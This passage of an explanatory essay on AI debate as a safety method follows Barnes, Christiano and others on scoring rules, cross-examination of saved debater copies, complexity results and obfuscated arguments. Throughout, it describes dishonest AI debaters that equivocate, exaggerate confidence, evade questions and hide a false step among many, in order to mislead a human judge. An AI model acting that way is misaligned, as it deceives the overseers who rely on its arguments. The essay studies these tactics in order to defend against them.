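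A simpler reward has the same weakness. In the Alignment Forum post *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) asked which instructions to the judge would make debate work. Vanessa Kosoy replied that judges should state their honest opinion. If they give probability p₁ to the first debater's answer and p₂ to the second's, the first debater could receive p₁ − p₂ and the second p₂ − p₁. In the example above, confusing the judge would raise the dishonest debater's reward from −0.8 to 0. abramdemski objected instead that two debaters who give the same answer would both receive 0, so their debate would provide no training signal.

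Debaters also need to state probabilities, because they are often uncertain about a sub-claim. Barnes and Christiano show that a judge who chooses the better answer then rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. The dishonest debater's figure is closer whenever the claim is true, so a judge who prefers the closer figure will side with the dishonest debater 98 per cent of the time.

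Their solution is to score the debaters' probabilities with a proper scoring rule and train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. With natural logarithms, a debater who states probability p scores ln(p) if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) if it is false.

| Debater | Stated probability | Score if true | Score if false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
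| Honest | 98% | −0.0202 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Dishonest | 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The expected score weights the "true" column by 0.98 and the "false" column by 0.02. The dishonest debater still scores higher 98 times in 100, but only by about 0.02 each time. The honest debater scores higher by about 5.3 in the other two cases, which is enough to give the honest debater the higher expected score.

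The calculation depends on somebody finding out whether the claim is true. In a debate, the judge's opinion replaces that outcome, and the judge may be unable to tell a probability of 98 per cent from one of 99.99 per cent. Barnes and Christiano partly worked out two honest arguments about physics puzzles. On the points left to the judge, the debaters' largest disagreement was about 100 per cent against 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano think that requirement is probably unreasonable.

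Ambiguity also causes a problem because a scoring rule works only for definite events. The dishonest debater can assign a probability of 99.99 per cent to each premise of the iceberg argument. If the judge scores each premise on whichever reading the debater is defending at the time, both predictions look excellent.

Another of Barnes and Christiano's rules helps to explain what is wrong with an equivocation. An honest debater may know that two claims cannot both be true without knowing which one is false. Giving each claim 50 per cent would not show that they conflict. The rules therefore let the debater give the first claim 50 per cent and the second 0 per cent on the assumption that the first is true. The two premises of an equivocation conflict in the same way, but the judge will see this only by holding both to the same reading.

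### Conceded and missing objections

When a debate ends with claims that nobody disputes any longer, the judge has to decide what to infer from that. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, a debater responds to each objection by conceding or challenging it. If rounds remain but no challenged objection is left, judges should assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection after hearing a debate about it. They should also assume that there are no obvious further objections they would probably have accepted.

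Barnes and colleagues are fairly sure that these assumptions are wrong, because debaters also object and concede for tactical reasons. A dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning the debate has an incentive to make any objection that has a better chance of succeeding. The honest debater has an incentive to challenge the objection only if they are more likely to win that dispute than to win the debate after conceding. If those chances are 85 and 90 per cent, the honest debater will concede an objection they would probably have defeated, and the judge will wrongly take it to be valid. The right inference depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

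Paul Christiano offered a partial answer in the discussion that abramdemski started. If no time remains, the judge should make a best guess. If there is time for N + 1 more steps and nobody challenges any statement, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended any of their statements in a debate of length N. Christiano noted that this assumption fails early in training. Even at the end of training, the lack of a challenge shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from such a debate. He described the question of what a judge can infer from two defensible answers as "basically the open research question".

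abramdemski also worried that debaters who know when the debate will end can save indefensible claims for the last moment, when nobody has time to refute them. Christiano's view was that, at that stage, the judge should accept an argument only if its premises and the inference are self-evident. A debater who admits to being unsure would then do better than one who claims certainty without support.

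A dishonest debater can equivocate and still satisfy the assumption that every unchallenged statement is defensible, because Christiano's rule does not require the debater to defend both premises on the same reading.

Michael and colleagues describe a more cautious fallback, in which the judge decides a debate only when one side has given positive proof of its answer. An honest debater who overlooks the second reading of a phrase would then not lose just for failing to object. But this fallback gives up some of the power of the original proposal, in which a debater's failure to refute an argument could be reliable evidence that the argument is correct. Michael and colleagues hope that judges can return to using this evidence as debaters improve and judges learn how far to rely on debaters' skill.

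## How cross-examination makes a debater fix a meaning

Cross-examination makes a debater say what a phrase means without knowing which reading will be useful. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it wrote the phrase, and uses the reply to decide which premise to attack. Barnes and colleagues, who trace the idea to a conversation with Chelsea Voss, added it to rules under which a debate narrows, round by round, to one small dispute.

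### The rules of a round

Each round starts with a claim, which one debater defends, and an objection to it, which the other defends. In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. A round has four steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each argument consists of two to four claims, and it has to fit into 250 characters together with the claim or objection it supports.
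2. Both debaters read the other's argument and write objections, again at the same time. They can object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together. They can raise as many objections as they like within another 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. A debater who challenges an objection accepts that the whole debate may depend on it.
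4. One challenged objection goes forward. Together with the claim it attacks, it opens the next round.

The debate ends when it reaches a fixed number of rounds or when no challenged objection is left. The judge then receives all the rounds in one document and decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it. The judge's decision on this one point determines who wins the whole debate.

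The debaters write simultaneously because the team worried that speaking first or last might be an advantage. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, also worried that building a case and attacking one might not be equally easy, which is a known problem in policy debate (a form of competitive debating). Under these rules, each debater has to build a case and attack the other's.

To save space, debaters can number pieces of text and write, for example, that "(3) implies (4)". The judge can trust that each number stands for exactly the text it labels. This prevents a debater from misquoting the opponent, but the debaters can still disagree about what the quoted words mean.

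Barnes and Christiano later changed how the debaters choose the next dispute. If a random draw decides who chooses, a dishonest debater can return to the same question every time they win the draw, and the debate may never reach a point that the judge can understand. Under the revised rules, a debater has to give up a small part of their score to choose. If only one debater is willing to do this, that debater chooses. If both are willing, a random draw decides between them, and if neither is, the debate ends.

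People need practice to play this game well. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (2020), the team called its rules "somewhat complicated" and offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more.

### Questioning a saved copy

Instead of writing an argument, a debater can cross-examine by writing a question about an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer. A copy of the debater who wrote that text, as they were just after writing it, answers the question. The question and answer can each be at most 200 characters. They appear in the transcript where the questioner's argument would have gone, with a label showing who answered.

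The copy has only the information the debater had at that moment. That doesn't include which part of the argument became the subject of the next round, so the copy can't identify which reading is safe.

Researchers can save an AI debater together with the text it had seen and run it again from that point many times. The copies cannot communicate with each other. The opposing debater may therefore ask them the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

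Repeated questions make it risky for a dishonest debater to answer at random. If each copy is equally likely to say "only the ice" or "the ice and the air", ten copies will produce both answers 99.8 per cent of the time. If each copy says "only the ice" with a probability of 90 per cent, at least one of the ten will still give the other answer 65 per cent of the time.

However, a dishonest debater can also use the right to choose an answer. If an honest debater's copies each have a 2 per cent chance of answering carelessly, the opponent has an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one careless answer from ten copies. The opponent can then show the judge that answer and leave out the other nine.

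A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues asked whether honest debaters might also seem inconsistent because they use a term in more than one sense. For example, a correct argument might use x for 4 in one place and for 2 in another, because the debater squared it in one of them. The commenter thought context would probably resolve this. Each question concerns a particular passage that the copy has just written, so an honest copy can say which value it meant there.

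The copy can only report what the debater had in mind. In the same discussion, a member of the team said that a question written by a debater means whatever a snapshot of that debater would say it means. Someone who asks "Should I eat whatever you think I should eat?" doesn't know what the other person thinks, so they can't say whether this amounts to asking about potatoes. They can say that if the other person recommends potatoes, it does.

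The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to show, so most of the questioning need not take up the judge's time. The honest debater can also wait until a phrase matters and still get an answer from before the attack.

A commenter on the post by Barnes and Christiano suggested that debaters could also commit themselves by writing out their whole arguments in advance, with each free to quote short passages from the other's text. A member of the team replied that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full. In cross-examination, the opponent can ask about any detail, and the debater has to write down only the details asked about.

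### Nine primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues demonstrate the procedure with the debate about primes. There are eight primes up to 20 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), so a debater who claims there are nine must count an extra one in some part of that range. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four, and they debate that count in the next round.

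The dishonest debater now defends the total of five by claiming that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10.

Under this definition, the addition is sound but the second count is wrong. The honest debater objects to that count, so the last round is about whether the interval contains one prime or two. The honest debater shows the judge the copy's definition, and the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10.

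If the copy had answered that "between" includes 5, the honest debater would have accepted both counts and objected to the addition.

| Definition of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the interval | What is wrong with the argument | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excluded | 7 | The interval contains one prime, not two | To the second count |
| 5 included | 5 and 7 | The two counts both include 5 | To adding the counts |

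The honest debater asks first because the dishonest debater may choose which objection goes forward. Once the honest debater has the answer, they need to raise only the objection that fits it.

Conceding the objection doesn't help the dishonest debater either. Suppose they have excluded 5 and now concede that there is only one prime between 5 and 10. The concession becomes part of their argument, which now has three primes up to 5 and one more, for the honest debater's total of four.

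The dishonest debater can still try to change the definition in the last round by saying that the interval includes 5. But the judge has just read the copy's statement that the interval starts above 5.

### Three replies about the iceberg

The iceberg debate needs a longer question because the ambiguous phrase isn't defined in mathematical notation. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Barnes and colleagues have the honest debater ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. They consider three replies and suggest basing the next move on the reply the copies give most often.

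If the copies answer "only the ice", the ice's displacement increases, so the honest debater should attack the step from there to the overflow. The tub overflows only if the total displacement increases, and the argument now covers only the ice. To defend that step, the dishonest debater must treat "displacement" as the total, and the honest debater can then quote the copies' answer.

If the copies say "the ice and the air", Barnes and colleagues recommend attacking the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. On this reading, the air is part of the iceberg, and it escapes rather than sinks. The dishonest debater might answer that the remaining ice does sink. This is true, but it treats the iceberg as only the ice, which contradicts the copies' answer. The honest debater could also attack the claim about displacement, since the ice and air together displace as much water before the air escapes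 as after.

The copies may also refuse to answer or say that neither option is correct. The honest debater should then rephrase the question to deal with the complaint. If the opponent keeps avoiding an answer, the honest debater can quote the exchange to show the judge the evasion.

An evasive answer also limits what the dishonest debater can argue later. Suppose the honest debater asks whether some claim C is true, and the copy replies that C is badly framed and neither true nor false. If the dishonest debater later relies on C, the honest debater can show the judge that reply. Barnes and colleagues expect this to stop pure evasion from working, because a debater must eventually make specific claims to support an answer.

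But a debater sometimes has good reason to refuse both options. One who meant the displacement that the ice's weight causes would be right to say that neither fits. The honest debater can offer a third option in the next question, but the judge may struggle to tell a fair complaint from a delaying tactic. Barnes and colleagues say only that they hope rephrasing and quoting will be enough to deal with this reply.

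They also report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. They don't compare how often judges chose correctly with and without it, so the case for it rests mostly on the reasoning in these examples.

### What the judge has to notice

Without cross-examination, the judge has to work out whether "the iceberg's displacement" has changed meaning between rounds. If the honest debater can quote two conflicting answers that the other debater gave in cross-examination, the judge only has to notice the conflict and rule against the debater who gave them.

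A single quotation is often enough to show a conflict, because the judge can compare it with the opponent's current argument. For example, the copy may have said "only the ice" when the opponent now needs to include the air as well.

Cross-examination changes the judge's work less if the dishonest debater answers consistently. It fixes what the claim means, but it exposes no contradiction, so the judge still has to work out why the claim is wrong. In the primes debate, this means testing a few small numbers. In the iceberg debate, it means seeing that more ice under water need not raise the water level.

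Answers can also differ in wording without differing in meaning. One commenter gave the example of a debater who says "dog" and a copy who says "canine". The difference is usually irrelevant, but it might matter in some arguments. The judge has to decide whether two answers conflict, and a dishonest debater has a reason to phrase them so that the judge can't easily tell.

### Replaying the debate with human players

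Nobody can copy a person in the middle of a debate, so to test the rules on people, Barnes and colleagues looked for games that would give players the same incentives. One of these games relies on good faith and lets the players go back and replay part of the debate.

Suppose Alice is the honest debater and Bob the dishonest one. In a late round, Alice asks Bob what he meant by a phrase he used in an early round, and his answer surprises her. They return to that early round, and Bob confirms how he will answer the question. They replay the debate from there, and Alice can choose different objections because she now knows his answer.

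Suppose that in the iceberg debate, Alice denies that displacement increases because she expects Bob to say that "displacement" includes the air. When Bob says that he meant only the ice, they go back to her choice of premise, and she attacks the step to the overflow instead. Bob no longer benefits from waiting to see which premise she attacks before he says what he meant.

If the players reach the end without going back again, each could predict the other's answer to every question they wanted to use. Barnes and colleagues consider this equivalent to both players committing to those answers in advance. This procedure makes Bob keep to one meaning but doesn't punish him for trying to change it, whereas an AI debater can lose the debate because its copies disagree.

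The game could take an enormous amount of time unless the players cooperate. A player who expects to lose could stop the debate from ever finishing by repeatedly claiming to be surprised. The players must also explain what they mean as fully as they can, or they will keep having to go back because of honest misunderstandings. Barnes and colleagues accept these conditions because they are using people as stand-ins for AI systems. They think it is reasonable to assume good faith if a working mechanism already exists for AI systems and the only difficulty is getting people to imitate it.

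### Teams of two

The other substitute gives each debater a partner who stands in for the saved copy. The partners leave the room before the debate starts. Alice and Bob can write as many notes as they like about what they mean. Both of them can read these notes, but the judge cannot.

If Alice suspects that Bob has adapted an answer to the current state of the debate, she can challenge it. Bob's partner then reads the debate and the notes only up to the passage the question was about, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

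If Bob has kept to one meaning and described it in his notes, the two answers should look alike, and Alice's partner can do no better than chance. If Bob has changed his meaning, his answer will probably suit his current argument suspiciously well, so Alice's partner should be right more than half of the time. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version and expected it to need further work.

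Commenters soon found ways to abuse it. Barnes and colleagues don't say what happens if the guess is wrong, or if the answers are identical or differ only in style. Even if a wrong guess loses the debate, a team that expects to lose has a reason to challenge. Suppose Bob's team has a 20 per cent chance of convincing the judge. If Bob challenges an honest answer from Alice, his partner can guess at random and win half the time. One commenter pointed out this incentive, and another called it a fatal flaw and argued that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning.

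A challenge also gives the challenger's partner more information, because that partner reads the whole debate while the other team's partner reads only the earlier part. The commenter who pointed out the incentive to guess said that a debater caught between two conflicting answers could call a challenge just to let their partner see which one the team now needs. But allowing only one challenge per debate would let the dishonest team use it up early and leave the honest team without one.

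The commenter who saw a fatal flaw in the guessing proposed replacing it with a yes-or-no question from Alice. Bob answers it, his partner answers it from the earlier notes, and Alice wins if the answers differ. Alice's partner takes no part, so nobody can win by a lucky guess about who wrote what. But Alice could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well answer differently, such as a harder version of the question about a tree falling in an empty forest.

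Another participant pointed out that Bob and his partner could agree to answer "yes" to everything. To counter this, someone could randomly reverse the question for one of them, asking Bob whether the animal is a dog and his partner whether it is not a dog. Alice could also word her questions so that a "yes" helps her argument.

Yes-or-no questions also reveal less about what a debater has in mind. In a game where Bob thinks of a word and Alice tries to guess it, Bob can cheat by switching to another word that fits his previous answers. If Bob and his partner both have to name the word, their answers will reliably match only if Bob wrote it in his notes and stuck to it. If Alice can only ask whether the notes contain a word, Bob can leave the word out and write a note telling his partner to answer "yes".

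Another commenter worried that Bob's partner might predict the rest of the debate and give the answer Bob would need. This commenter preferred not to use the earlier version of the debater. Instead, Alice would question Bob himself as soon as she suspected that he was exploiting an ambiguity. If his answer protected the premise she was attacking, she would drop that attack and start again on the other premise. The debate would take longer, but Bob's partner would have nothing to gain from predicting its course.

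In the version that Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020, when a debater asks a cross-examination question about a statement, a teammate of the person who made it reads the debate up to that statement and answers. This involves no guessing, so a losing team can no longer win half of its debates by making baseless challenges. The teammate depends on the debater's notes, which gives both sides a reason to write down clearly what they mean. If an honest debater's notes leave out a definition, their own teammate may still contradict them. This would not happen to an AI system whose copy remembers what it meant.

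## Whether the argument for cross-examination holds

The argument for cross-examination is that a dishonest debater's copies must either answer consistently, which exposes a false premise, or contradict one another in front of the judge. Barnes and colleagues work this out for phrases that a single question can clarify. They only hope that it also covers worse ambiguity, and they call their argument for that "hand-wavy". They think a dishonest debater might still win by mixing evasion and inconsistency.

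The dilemma works only if several things are true:

- The copies answer without knowing which premise the honest debater will attack.
- The dishonest debater has to say something specific to make progress.
- The judge recognises a real inconsistency and does not mistake a harmless difference for one.
- The honest debater can find out or predict what the copies will answer.
- Once the phrase has one meaning, the argument contains a flaw that the honest debater can find.

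### Copies that might guess the attack

Rerunning a saved model without the later text keeps the attack out of the copy's input, but the copy might still infer the attack from the wording of the question. In the iceberg debate, "When you said the displacement increases, did you count the air?" suggests that the honest debater doubts the increase, so "only the ice" is the safe answer. "When you said the increase makes the tub overflow, did you count the air?" suggests that "the ice and the air" is safer.

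A correct guess helps the dishonest debater only if the honest debater has already settled on an attack. One who waits for the answer can attack whichever premise it leaves exposed. Asking both questions might also produce two conflicting answers that the honest debater can quote. Neutral wording matters most late in a debate, when the honest debater has already attacked one premise and can no longer switch to the other. The question that Barnes and colleagues use lists the two readings side by side and gives no hint of an attack, so this assumption looks fairly safe for AI debaters.

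### Debaters who never commit

Barnes and colleagues expect evasion to fail because nobody can support an answer without making specific claims. But a copy can answer every question with another ambiguous phrase. If asked about "the iceberg's displacement", it might say it means displacement in the ordinary sense. If asked whether that includes the air, it might say it includes whatever belongs to the iceberg.

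The honest debater could escape this by asking about a consequence. Would the claim that displacement increases be false if the ice and the air together displaced as much water afterwards as before? If a copy says yes, it has accepted the wider reading, and if it says no, it has admitted that the increase need not make the tub overflow. This works because everybody agrees on what it means for water to spill. In a debate about whether a policy is fair, the conclusion would be as vague as the claims supporting it, and the honest debater might find no such question.

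An evasive debater may also be content with a draw. In her interview with Filan, Barnes said the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that cross-examination may create new ways to delay and confuse a debate. They plan to look for such strategies in practice and then change the rules, but this plan does not yet answer the objection.

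### Honest copies that disagree

A dishonest debater can ask a question so obscure that honest copies disagree about it. Commenters raised this objection about human partners who answer from notes, but it applies to AI systems too. Suppose an honest debater never considered some side issue, and each copy says yes 70 per cent of the time when forced to answer yes or no. Ten copies will then give both answers 97 per cent of the time. A judge looking for lies may be unable to tell this disagreement from equivocation.

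Honest copies could reply that they have no view on the question and that their argument does not depend on it. The judge could also disregard a conflict unless the argument depends on one of the answers. For example, the dishonest iceberg argument works only if the displacement excludes the air at one step and includes it at another. It does not depend on whether an iceberg that has lost its air is still the same iceberg.

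But dishonest copies can also claim to have had no view, and a judge who does not understand the subject may not know which details an argument needs. Barnes suggested to Filan that debaters could hold a separate debate about whether a claim relied on a dubious persuasive strategy. They could argue in the same way about whether a conflict is relevant, although that debate would also use ambiguous language.

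### What debate can settle in theory

The most precise support for cross-examination comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time and memory a computer needs to answer them. A computation takes polynomial time if doubling the length of the question multiplies the work by no more than some fixed factor. It takes exponential time if, for example, each extra symbol in the question doubles the work. Theorists treat polynomial time as practical, while exponential time soon exceeds what any computer can do as questions get longer.

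Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and let the debaters compute without limit. Which questions the judge can settle then depends on the help it gets.

| Procedure | Class | Questions in the class |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | P | A computer can answer them in polynomial time |
| One expert offers a solution and the judge checks it | NP | A computer can check a solution to them in polynomial time |
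| Two debaters argue and the judge picks the winner | PSPACE | A computer can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| The debaters can also cross-examine copies | NEXP | A computer can check a solution to them in exponential time |

Debate reaches PSPACE because each debater has to prepare for every reply. Alice can force a win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge accepts her answer. Every PSPACE question can take this form. Debate without cross-examination can't answer questions outside PSPACE, because a computer could play through all the possible debates one after another and work out who wins, using only enough memory for about one transcript.

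### A computation too large to describe

Debate can handle a very long computation if the judge can read the contents of the computer's memory, called its state. The debaters keep halving the part of the computation they disagree about, as they halved the range in the prime-counting debate, until only a single step is left.

Barnes and colleagues consider a case where this fails, in which a Turing machine's state is longer than the whole debate. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Suppose it runs for 1,048,576 steps and its tape holds a million zeros and ones. Twenty halvings would narrow the dispute to one step, but the debaters can't write out even one complete state for the judge. They have to summarise it, and many different states fit the same summary.

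The machine starts in state A. The dishonest debater claims that it is in state B halfway through and wrongly claims that it ends in state C. After this first division, the honest debater needs only one question to decide which half to attack. Running the machine from A leads to one midpoint, and reaching C would require a different one. (The example assumes that only one midpoint leads to C.) The two midpoints differ in at least one symbol, so the honest debater asks what that symbol is in B. If the answer matches the true midpoint, the honest debater attacks the second half. Otherwise, the honest debater attacks the first half.

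After the next division, the debaters have only summaries of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch. Some exact versions of the middle state may follow from a version of the start, and others may lead to a version of the end, even though no version does both. This is the iceberg problem with an ambiguous description that may have exponentially many readings. Debaters can't work out which half to attack by asking any practical number of ordinary questions.

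With cross-examination, the honest debater can rely on copies saved at the start of the debate. Suppose that, for every symbol at every moment, more than half of these copies would give the same answer. The honest debater treats those answers as commitments, which together describe an exact state for every moment, although nobody writes the states down. The sequence ends in the wrong state, so at least one step must break the machine's rules. At each division, the honest debater attacks a half that contains such a step.

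When one step is left, the dishonest debater has to state the few symbols involved. If they match the commitments, the judge can see that the step breaks the rules. If they don't, the honest debater asks the saved copies for the symbol that has changed, to show the judge the contradiction. Each copy gives the committed answer more than half of the time, so at least one of ten copies will give it in more than 99.9 per cent of cases.

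### Why copies reach NEXP

The Turing machine follows fixed rules, but many NEXP questions also involve an exponentially long solution. For example, a short rule might describe an enormous network of linked points, and the question might be whether every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no two linked points have the same colour. A debater who says yes could never write out the colouring, but the opponent can ask copies of that debater for the colour of any point.

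If no valid colouring exists, every consistent set of answers gives at least one pair of linked points the same colour. An opponent who knows which pair can ask one copy about the first point and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows what the other has been asked, so they can't coordinate their answers. If copies give different colours for the same point, the opponent can show that inconsistency instead.

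László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund used the same kind of separation in 1991. They proved that a polynomial-time verifier can settle exactly the NEXP questions by interrogating several experts who cannot communicate with one another. The experts may all be working together to deceive the verifier, so the verifier has to ask random questions that are likely to expose an error. In debate, the questions are instead chosen by the opponent, who knows where the error is. The two methods may also be historically connected, as Barnes told Filan that Chelsea Voss had worked on a similar mechanism for some complexity class, but Barnes did not remember the details.

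Complexity theorists expect NEXP to be larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. Barnes and colleagues work through only part of the argument in their write-up and link to a separate proof for the rest. One commenter found the proof hard to follow and asked for a statement in standard terms.

### What the theorem assumes

The honest debater in these examples has to find one bad step or one badly coloured pair among exponentially many. Barnes and Christiano point out that the PSPACE and NEXP results both require debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a much smaller class whose members have a short proof that the judge can check using random choices. Irving and colleagues had already described their complexity results as "analogies only".

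The honest debater also has to predict what the copies would say, because a tape with a million symbols is too long to ask about in full. Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater knows everything the other knows, since they are copies of one model. A commenter doubted this, arguing that if two copies race to solve different puzzles, each will concentrate on its own and learn little about the other's. Another participant replied that the debaters could share activations (a model's internal calculations) as well as weights (the numbers it learns in training). One model would then in effect speak for both sides, though the participant was fairly uncertain about this detail. The iceberg debate does not depend on shared knowledge, because the honest debater can just ask.

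Like the other formal results, the theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. Nobody has a complete mathematical description of human judgement, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats it as a black box, which the debaters and the judge can consult but not look inside. Some of the best-known theorems about interrogating a single expert are false when the computation includes a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that competition between two debaters avoids this problem. Under their rules, an honest debater with polynomial time can win against a dishonest one with unlimited time, and the number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the computation. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that a person could check in principle.

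Some of this work uses cross-examination for purposes other than fixing meanings. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a version from Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which human judgements are partly random. One debater states the probability that the next symbol will be a one. Each debater then gets a random number from a copy of the other, and the two numbers together determine the symbol, so neither debater can steer it.

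The number of judgements can be very large even if it does not grow. The formula depends on K, which measures how strongly errors in individual judgements can affect the final answer. For K = 1, settling one dispute takes about 20 million samples (using natural logarithms).

The judge in this version also ignores errors below a threshold, which is 1/600 for K = 1. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use this tolerance to bias many reports slightly without losing the debate. The verdict may still be correct, but the transcript reveals information about a second question that the judge never asked, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for a persistent bias across several rounds, which adds to the judge's work. This is a mathematical result about small numerical biases, but an equivocating debater could similarly rely on differences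 too small to challenge one at a time.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses "cross-examination" for another game, in which one debater carries out a computation and the other checks a single step. It proves that the judge may need to read very little, because the number of bits grows at most with the logarithm of the size of the circuit (a diagram of simple logical operations) that computes the answer. These results do not involve asking saved copies what an ambiguous word meant.

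### Whether the game has an equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues worry that training might never settle on a stable strategy. A dishonest debater under cross-examination has to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose unless they choose the same move, and they cannot coordinate without the other team knowing.

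A team that always plays rock loses to one that plays paper, which loses to one that plays scissors, and so on. Ordinary players avoid this cycle by choosing at random. But teammates who choose at random match only one time in three. A team that always plays rock beats them in seven games out of nine, so random play is not stable either.

Barnes and colleagues think that the formal version of their debate game has no equilibria. In the rock-paper-scissors example, random play by everyone is an equilibrium if only one player can change strategy at a time, because a player with a random partner will match one time in three whatever they choose. There is no equilibrium if both members of a team can change together. This second case is more relevant to AI training, because a change to a model affects all its copies.

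The dishonest debater might learn to say "only the ice" until the honest debater learns to attack the inference, and then switch to "the ice and the air". This cycle is mainly a problem when there are too many details to ask about, because an honest debater who asks before attacking can deal with either answer. Cycling would still undermine the hope that self-play leads to stable honesty. Irving and colleagues warned that if training is unstable, debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose when those arguments reappear.

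### What has been tried

The main evidence that cross-examination helps real judges is its developers' impression that it does, since neither of their 2020 write-ups gives an accuracy figure for it. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that the team thought its rule changes had fixed some problems, including ambiguity. The team did much of its testing internally, and Barnes played both debaters in at least one debate.

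*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outside challengers in August 2020, beginning a more demanding test. The questions included physics puzzles and a few problems in probability and statistics. The team expected an honest debater who understood the answer and had practised to win. It planned a small pilot to find gaps in the experimental rules. If the debate rules held up, it would recruit more opponents or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

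Barnes and Christiano later described how they chose judges. Workers from Positly, an online service for recruiting research participants, had judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive. The team therefore accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement ensured that the debate questions would still be hard for them. But the update does not give the outside challengers' win rate or the same judges' results without cross-examination.

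Later experiments do not appear to have filled this gap. A direct test would have judges decide the same questions with and without cross-examination, in debates where the dishonest debaters equivocate on purpose. If language models were the debaters, the test would no longer need human teams or replayed rounds.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a forum post by a former competitive debater, recommends a different kind of cross-examination. In American policy debate, after each speaker's first speech, a member of the other team questions them for three minutes. This lacks the main protection of questioning a saved copy, because the speaker has heard everything said so far and can adapt their answers to the attack they expect. The post reports no experimental results. Its author found the 2020 write-ups only after publishing it and suggested revisiting them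 with today's more capable models.

Two commenters who have competed in debating and worked on AI debate were sceptical. They thought human competitions were more useful for showing how debate fails, for example when speakers adopt buzzwords or talk very fast because judges reward it. One also said that extra roles and rules could make a debate harder to analyse mathematically and weaken the benefits of self-play, so introducing them would need a strong justification.

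## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Cross-examination can establish what a dishonest debater means, but that helps only if the honest debater can then find the false step. In late 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often write an argument with so many steps that neither side can tell which few are false, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

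To a judge, an obfuscated argument can look just like equivocation, because in both cases one debater insists that something is wrong and the other has a good answer to each particular challenge. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater knows that the meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" has changed and struggles only to show it. But in an obfuscated argument, every term may be clear. Copies of the opponent would all define the terms the same way, and they couldn't say which step is false because they don't know either.

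### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a practical amount of time on today's computers. Suppose two debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater says that it does, because a reliable test shows that the number is not prime. The proof that the test is reliable has two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composite numbers correctly. The dishonest debater chooses a number X and argues:

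1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Therefore, RSA-2048 has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. Anyone who could always pick the false claim could factor RSA-2048 by halving the range of possible factors about 1,000 times.

The example works only if both claims are limited to numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 has one prime factor below its square root and one above, so without the limit the honest debater could tell which claim to attack from the size of X alone. The limit doesn't weaken the dishonest argument, because a number with no prime factor up to its square root is prime.

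The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, saying that either the lemma or the inference must be wrong but they can't tell which. As the debaters break both arguments into smaller steps, the judge keeps seeing the same dispute, in which one debater says a step is correct and the other says it is probably correct but might not be. Because every step of the honest argument is correct and almost every step of the dishonest one is too, the judge can tell the two arguments apart only by checking a great many steps.

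Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If so, failing to find an error in the proof is good evidence that it has none, while failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. They expect other cases to be harder to distinguish, and point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

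### One false step among many

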